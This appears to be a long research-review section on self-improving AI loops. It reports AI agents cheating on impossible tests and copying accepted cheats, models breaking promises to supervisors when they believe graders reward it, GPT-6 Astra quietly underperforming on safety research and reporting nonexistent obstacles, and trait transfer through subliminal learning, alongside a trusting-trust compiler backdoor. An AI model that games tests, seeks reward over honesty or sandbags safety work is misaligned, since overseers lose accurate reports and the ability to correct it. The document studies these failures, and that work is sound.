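When an archive accepts a cheat, later agents can inherit it in their code or see it and copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, each with its design and predictions recorded before it began. The experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' programs, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

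Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied it. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission. They may also copy a cheat because the record shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats.

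Most of these results concern one model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had begun with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

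A loop that copies winners creates conditions similar to those in Vaid's experiments, although Vaid's agents were solving problems rather than rewriting themselves. Agents in the loop see the code of successful predecessors, learn which versions scored well, and may be prompted to find out why. The earlier pseudocode also adds every result to the history before deciding whether to keep the change, so later agents would see rejected cheats too. The experiments suggest that a loop should label a change as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the history might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

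A teammate's warning about the faulty test worked better before the cheat was labeled "accepted." With the warning, the cheating rate was 20 percent when the cheat had no label and 82 percent when it already had that label.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes what may be a real example, in which misbehaviour spread among OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. It cautions that the agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

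### Models as judges

Instead of running many tests, a loop can have a model judge which version is better, as SIFT does, or have the agent write its own tests. This helps only if the model is better at recognising good work than at producing it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) credits *Mind the Gap*, by Song and colleagues, with relating self-improvement to this gap between generation and verification.

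For example, suppose a model writes a correct program 60 percent of the time. When it judges those programs, it accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. About 82 percent of the accepted programs are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepted 80 percent of both kinds, the figure would stay at 60 percent however many times it judged them.

The size of the gap depends on what the judge has to notice. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. Code that treats one test input as a special case is easy to spot, but it is harder to notice what a test fails to check. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers most often named weak test coverage as the problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and AI reviewers did so in 4.1 percent.

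Adding more judges from the same model family may not help much. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* reports that 30 agents running two Claude models tended to fail on the same tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, most agents failed, so a majority vote would have been wrong 42 percent of the time. Individual agents failed 36 percent of the time on average, and the difference was within the margin of error, so voting brought no visible gain. These agents were solving tasks rather than judging solutions, but judges with the same training could easily share blind spots too.

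One safeguard is to require any model that calls a patch wrong to supply a script that shows the error. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, two families of models judged patches that had passed the tests under this rule, and the researchers ran the scripts. Both families called 172 patches wrong without supplying a script that worked, and the researchers left those patches undecided.

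Tests that an agent writes for itself have a similar weakness. If the model is wrong about what a program should do, its test will probably contain the same error, and the program will pass. The tests in *SWE-ABS* avoided much of this problem because the model that wrote them had access to the correct fix. A seed improver that adds something new to its scaffold has no correct version to work from.

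*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the judges evolve along with the agents, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed judge or reach its highest score. A new judge replaces the old one only if it does well against known correct answers that do not depend on any judge. Without this check, agents and judges could evolve together in ways that raise the scores without improving the work.

### Human review

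People can notice problems that the tests don't cover, but they are slow. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks took more than 800 individual reviews, and its study of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,400.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of its code. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. At half an hour per fix, an engineer would need ten working weeks to review them. Anthropic compares the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole process becomes when only one part is sped up. If writing code takes 80 percent of the time and review takes 20, making the writing eight times faster makes the whole process only 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the process would be only five times faster.

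To relieve the bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can enter Anthropic's code base. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, and Anthropic does not report how often it objects to good code. Many false alarms would create more work for people.

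When human time is scarce, checking the tests may be more useful than reading every change, because a corrected test improves every later decision that relies on it. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the share of bad changes that pass from 10 to 1 percent would remove 81 of the 90 bad changes before anyone had to read them.

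## Accepting a change because it is proved better

Unlike tests, which examine a sample of cases, a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed the Gödel machine around this advantage and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Nobody has built a full version, but machine-checked proofs about ordinary software became much easier to produce in 2026, and some of them could be useful in a seed improver.

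### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and may do this badly. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to any part of the code, including itself. It reasons from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. The axioms describe:

- the hardware, down to how each instruction changes the memory
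- the machine's own starting code
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probabilities
- the costs and rewards of its actions, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code.

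The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only in permitted ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so they can't produce an invalid one. They also write candidate replacements for the machine's code. The search succeeds when it proves a statement of this form, where *u* is the utility function and *t* is a moment in the near future:

*u*(switch to the new code at time *t*) > *u*(keep the old code at time *t*)

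The machine then checks that time *t* has not already passed, waits until *t*, and runs the new code, which may replace all of the old code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do with its old code, including finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite that brings a small gain now but prevents a larger one later therefore fails the test. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. If the designers can state the utility function formally and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

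Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but a tiny improvement can count as optimal if the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find a large one. The axioms must be true as well as consistent. If they describe a faulty sensor as reliable, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### Why nobody has built one

Some improvements would be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the change takes a thousand steps to install and saves a million steps over the machine's lifetime. The machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility before or after it.

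Most useful changes to a coding agent are hard to prove better. To prove that a new editing tool will help, for example, the machine would need axioms about the tasks it will face and about how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the tool.

The search is also extremely slow. In Schmidhuber's example of a searcher, each proof-writing program gets a share of the time that shrinks with its length. In a language with 50 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets one part in 50<sup>20</sup> of the time, or about one part in 10<sup>34</sup>. A computer that ran a billion billion steps per second would take about 300 million years to run each step of that program. Schmidhuber's proof that the searcher is efficient treats this factor as a constant, because it is the same for easy and hard problems. A language model that guessed promising proofs could greatly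 shorten the search, but it could not supply the missing axioms.

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the usual kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unproved. So even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber argued that this should not worry anyone, since people cannot do much without a proof either. The experiments in earlier sections suggest otherwise, because every agent in them improved without a proof.

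### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A rewritten Gödel machine will usually rewrite itself again, so a proof that the first rewrite is good also has to cover the later ones. The machine cannot cover them by listing each one, because if it could predict every decision of a more intelligent successor, it would already be as intelligent.

People do something similar less formally. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they trusted it because they understood how it searched for good ones. Reasoning this way about a successor whose exact actions are unknown is called "Vingean reflection", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In early 2015, Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, posed the problem of how an agent can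 reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent.

Proof runs into an unexpected obstacle here. Suppose an agent, A, uses a formal system *T*, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A takes an action only if it has a proof in *T* that the action is safe. It now considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. The argument for building B seems simple:

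1. B will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever B does will be safe.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code. But it cannot prove line 2, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is then:

if *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*

In words, *T* can prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. If *T* could prove line 2 for every statement, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1 and contradict itself.

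The proof of the theorem is short. It uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *L*, then *P*." Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Within *T*, one can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. It can then also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. Together with *L*, this gives a proof of *P*.
2. By the assumption, if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. So if *T* proves *L*, then *P* is true.
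3. Step 2 is exactly what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. By step 2 again, *P* is true.

Agent A can still approve B if it checks all of B's future actions in advance. But that defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find actions A would never have thought of.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent that uses it will approve a successor with the same design, which will approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

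One partial solution is to give the first agent a stronger system than its successor. Add to *T* the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, and call the result *T*<sub>1</sub>. An agent using *T*<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*. Adding a similar axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub> gives *T*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*<sub>100</sub> can have a line of 100 approved successors, but each uses a weaker system than the one before, and the hundredth, which uses *T*, cannot approve another that uses *T*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions that avoid this loss. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

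Too much trust in a successor also causes problems. Suppose an agent must press a button once, at any time, and may leave the job to a successor it trusts to do it. Each agent can reason that the next will either press the button or find another that will, so none ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

Another approach replaces proof with degrees of belief. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a reasoner using this method learns to trust its own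 future beliefs. Roughly, it accepts a statement if it expects to be confident of it later. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may be. The guarantees also concern beliefs, so a designer would still have to explain how an agent should act on its beliefs and when it should trust a successor with a different design.

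In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

One of their assumptions concerns how well the agent can anticipate the best choice in the future. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated set of notes, relaxes it. If the agent's error is at most ε, the final guarantee weakens by only ε, so some self-modification might still look better to the agent than keeping its design, by up to that amount. To rule this out, the error would have to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, whichever modification it considers. The notes do not show that a real learning system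 would achieve this.

### How much the obstacle matters

Löb's theorem is hardly a problem for existing self-improving agents. It limits what a formal system can prove about itself, but it does not prevent anyone from trusting the system for other reasons. Mathematicians rely on arithmetic partly because it has never produced a contradiction. A coding agent that accepts a successor after 200 tests relies on evidence of the same general kind, though much weaker.

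The best argument for wanting proof anyway is that small risks add up. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that nobody detects, the total risk is about 0.1 percent after a thousand changes and 63 percent after a million. Tests are a poor way to establish rates this low. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 5 percent for 60 tests. Establishing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests, which would cost about $17.5 million per agent at the Darwin machine's cost per test.

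This matters more for a future system that makes millions of unsupervised changes than for a search like the Darwin machine's, which made 80 changes and kept its old versions. The argument also favors proof only if someone can formally define what counts as a disaster.

A simpler way to keep some of the benefits of proof is to have every version submit its proofs to the same checker, which none of them can alter. Each proof then shows that a particular piece of code has some property, for example that it never writes to another program's memory. No version has to prove that the checker is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. People have to trust the checker instead, and the successors cannot replace its logic with a better one. These drawbacks are minor for a loop that mostly rewrites software tools.

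### Machine-checked software in 2026

Until recently, proofs about real programs took too much work for a loop that changes its code every few hours. The standard example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Anyone who changes verified code may also have to repair the proof.

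Language models have changed this. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Random testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a precise statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash,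 a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq, an established proof checker, verified them.

The proofs in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 tested entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. Nobody could review proofs of this length by hand, but a proof checker can verify them automatically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

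Claude's proofs are weaker than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does what its specification requires. Claude's show only that the programs do not fail in certain ways, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file could pass. EconoTimes also notes that Claude's proofs assume a simplified computer, with one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Claude could not prove some targets. Even so, a loop like the ones described earlier could now produce a guarantee that used to take specialists years, at least for small components in a suitable language.

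Agents can also write a component and its proof together. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library that ten agents built and proved on their own in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs.

A proof is only as reliable as its checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core, called the kernel, checks proofs in Lean. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. A seed improver should use more than one kernel, because a loop that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a proof that exploited a bug in the checker.

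### Which properties people can state

Someone also has to write the statement that the proof establishes. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the software company Succinct reports that this was harder than the proofs themselves. People had to compare every definition with its intended meaning, and they spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until they were readable.

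An experiment by Anthropic gives a rough measure of how much it helps to have a good statement to prove. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in which a program broke one of its own rules. Using informal proofs of correctness, the model found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule and eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. Using ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without. The model may have remembered some of the bugs from its training data, but that would have helped it in both conditions.

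People can also misjudge what a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explained how the system could still have a bug. The proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

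Memory safety is among the easiest properties to state, because it means the same thing for nearly every program. Limits on what a program may reach are also fairly easy to state. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes a processor design in which the memory addresses a program uses also record the limits of the memory it may touch. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International gave machine-checked proofs of the design's key security properties. A sandbox could use such hardware to keep an agent from reaching the program that grades it. The proofs cover only the design, so a manufacturing fault could still break the protection.

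If a candidate replaces a routine with a faster one, the proof must show that both always give the same result. This works well for sorting a list or searching a file. It is harder for the arithmetic used in training, because computers round decimal numbers. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the answer. A faster routine that reorders its additions would therefore fail a test of exact equality, so the designers would have to state how much error they will accept. They would also need to measure the speed, which depends on the hardware.

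There is no agreed formal definition of "more capable". A higher score on a fixed benchmark is easy to define, but running the benchmark is how one finds the score, so a proof would add little. Capability on the tasks that people will bring next year is harder to define, because no complete list of those tasks exists. "Keeps its goals" is also hard to state formally, because no line of code or single weight contains a language model's goals. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even the designers of ordinary applications cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use them.

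A model's weights define an exact mathematical function, so proofs about them are possible in principle. Researchers have proved narrow facts about networks, for example that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a given picture will alter how a network classifies it. It is much harder to write a comparable statement about a language model. For example, stating that a model will never give dangerous advice would require a formal definition of dangerous advice.

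A recent kind of proof does cover large language models, but it establishes only which model produced a reply, and it is equally valid if the reply is wrong or harmful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes such a system. The prover first takes about 39 minutes to compute a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. Checking the proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens then takes about 17 seconds. Generating replies this way uses about 72 times the usual processor time. An auditor could use the system on a sample of replies to confirm that the successor model in use is the one that passed the tests.

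### Combining proofs and experiments

Proofs are therefore most useful for the parts of a seed improver that should stay the same while everything else changes. In the pseudocode given earlier, these were the outer loop, the sandbox and the grader. Their designers could prove a few properties of each before the first turn:

| Fixed part | What a proof could establish | What would remain uncertain |
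|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No candidate can write to files outside its own folder | Whether what it does inside the folder is useful |
| Budget counter | The number of model calls never exceeds the limit | Whether the agent spends the budget well |
| Log | Every command enters the log, and no candidate can edit it | Whether anyone interprets the log correctly |
| Grader | The score is the exact share of tests passed | Whether the tests measure the right thing |
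| Store of old versions | Restoring a version brings back exactly the same code | Whether the loop notices that it should restore one |

The agent could still rewrite its prompts, its tools and its way of searching for solutions, with experiments used to choose which rewrites to keep. To change a fixed part, it would have to supply a new proof, and a person would have to approve any change to the statement being proved. Because the fixed parts rarely change, the proofs would take little work compared with testing every candidate.

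Such proofs would have prevented several of the failures described earlier. STOP's improvers could not have dropped their limits on model calls, and the Darwin machine's agent could not have removed the markers from its log. An attempt to prove that accuracy never exceeds 100 percent would have exposed the error in STOP's first scoring program. But the proofs would not have caught the weak Django test, which tried only a text password, because the grader ran that test exactly as written.

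## Whether a successor keeps its predecessor's goals and flaws

The 2024 description gives a seed improver a starting goal that every later version should keep. The goal is a line of text in a prompt, so it is easy to copy, and designers can store it where no candidate can edit it. But how a model acts on that text depends on its weights. A new scaffold around the same model therefore keeps its predecessor's good and bad habits, while a new model may act differently on the same text. The description's tests check for lost abilities, so they could miss such a change.

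### Why an agent would want its successor to share its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect an agent to keep its goals. An agent judges its plans by its current goals. If those goals change, its future self will work towards something else, which is usually a bad outcome when judged by its current goals. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books has a reason to resist being changed to enjoy burning them, because it would later destroy what it now wants to protect. By the same reasoning, it would want any successor it builds to love books too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts new goals because others will then trust it more.

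The argument assumes an agent that has stable goals and chooses its actions for their long-term results. Language models fit this description only loosely, since a different prompt can change what they seem to be aiming at. A model that did fit would have a motive to pass on its goals, but it couldn't look them up among its billions of unlabelled weights or write them into another network. Its description of its goals may also be wrong, because that description is itself text it learned to produce. To shape a successor, it would have to write training data, train the new model and test how it behaves, as people do. It could start from a copy of its own weights, which would preserve much of its behaviour, but further training may change that behaviour in unexpected ways.

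A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would face its own alignment problem in getting a successor to share its goals. Peter Salib, an American law professor, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that such a model would have reason not to build a more capable successor, much as people have reason to worry about building one.

The strength of that reason depends on what a successor with different goals would do. Suppose a model can make one unit of progress toward its goals by itself, and a successor with the same goals would make ten. If a successor with different goals would make no progress toward the model's goals, building one is worthwhile when the chance of shared goals is above 10 percent. If it would instead set those goals back by ten units, the chance has to be above 55 percent. A model might also build a successor because it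 expects a rival to build one anyway. If a model's only goal is to finish its current task, its successor's goals would not matter to it.

### A flaw that disappears from the source code

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a flaw can survive in a series of programs without appearing in their source code. An attacker starts with a compiler written in its own language:

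1. The attacker edits the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. A second edit makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both edits whenever it translates that.
3. The attacker translates the edited source code once, which produces a tampered compiler, and then deletes both edits from the source.

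The tampered compiler puts the trap back each time it translates the clean source, so every later version has the trap even though the source code shows nothing wrong. GCC's three-stage test would not catch it, because stages 2 and 3 would both contain the trap and match exactly. David A. Wheeler later developed a defence that uses a second, independent compiler to translate the clean source. The resulting compiler then translates the same source again, and its output should be identical to the suspect compiler. A difference suggests that one of the compilers has added something.

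Monperrus sees a similar danger in coding agents, because a compromised model or hosting service could affect every program the agent writes. Another company may also update the weights. Monperrus recommends using a fixed version of the model in a controlled environment and recording everything the agent does, which would help to trace a flaw once somebody had noticed it. Wheeler's defence is hard to adapt, because two uncompromised models will write different programs from the same specification, so a difference between the programs proves little.

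### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Thompson's attack is deliberate, but models can also pass on traits without anyone intending it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answers that were not plain lists of numbers and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards.

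In another experiment, the teacher had picked up harmful behaviour from training on insecure code. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, or very similar ones. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

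δ = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

Δ · δ = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so a small step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whether the inputs are about owls or numbers. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its *J* is different and the argument fails.

The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that uses less computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes models for its customers. If the explanation is right, the risk from this route may be lower for a company that trains all of a successor's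 weights.

A seed improver could easily create the conditions for subliminal learning, for example by training a fresh copy of its base model on data its current model generated. Reading or filtering the data would not reliably prevent this. Starting from an unrelated base model should prevent subliminal learning, but the successor could still learn bad habits that are visible in the data.

It is hard to predict how widely an inherited flaw will affect a model's behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks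 but otherwise behaved about as well as the normal model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A self-improvement loop grades nearly everything its agents do, so even a flaw limited to graded tasks could be active for most of the work on a successor.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

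A successor can also develop a flaw that its predecessor never had. Reinforcement learning can spread any trait that happens to go with high-scoring answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

change in trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) / average of *w*

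Here *s* is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for answers without it, *w* is how strongly training favors an answer, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *s* and *w* vary together.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers sound very confident. These receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others receive 0.5, because the model tends to sound confident when it is right. If each round of training favors answers in proportion to their reward, the confident share rises to 23 percent after one round and 61 percent after ten, even though training never rewards confidence itself. In experiments with small language models, the equation closely matched such changes. Traits associated with high reward became more common, but only if they already appeared in some of the answers.

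One trait that could spread this way is reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even if the developers want something else. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 practice attempts cover 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 100 attempts to spread, but working out what the grader rewards may help in all 10,000. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework likewise predicts that, with the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

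Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues high grades and one that shares its developers' aims behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and received a task they could finish only by using it.

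The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. The table gives the share of tests in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

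The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers saw a similar but less uniform trend in coding style, where the documents described preferences for different ways of writing the same program. As a check, they compared the influence of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European regulation. Their relative influence changed little during training, so the models became more responsive to graders in particular.

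A blog post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. However, tests that state the grader's preferences in the prompt are unreliable, because some models recognise the test and side with the user, expecting a better mark for doing so. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training.

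The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the change in o3.

### Quiet underperformance on safety research

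A flaw in the current model matters more if that model has to find and fix the flaws in its successor. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra did safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles. One project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

OpenAI then measured the problem with pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the two tasks in each pair had the same technical content. They differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented the work as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap.

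Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately trying to obstruct safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 percent larger. Some of the tasks looked harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The researchers would then at least have known that the work was not done.

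The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the graders used in training scored quietly holding back somewhat higher than either refusing or doing the work, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap. A set of training examples also increased the model's tendency to stop work for invented safety reasons. When OpenAI subtracted the weight changes associated with those examples from the finished model, the gap disappeared. So the flaw may be repairable, although subtracting weight changes is not a normal training method and the result does not prove where the flaw came from.

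thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, points out that a model that did this consistently could preserve misalignment from one generation to the next, or make it worse. The harm would not require any plan. If an overcautious model does a poor job of testing a safeguard, people may conclude that the safeguard doesn't work and leave it out of the successor. Astra's behaviour also doesn't fit Salib's prediction very well, because a model that was reluctant to create a successor would have more reason to hold back on capabilities research.

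### Letting AI researchers repair the flaws

There is also good evidence that models can help remove flaws. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and shared the results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's other abilities.

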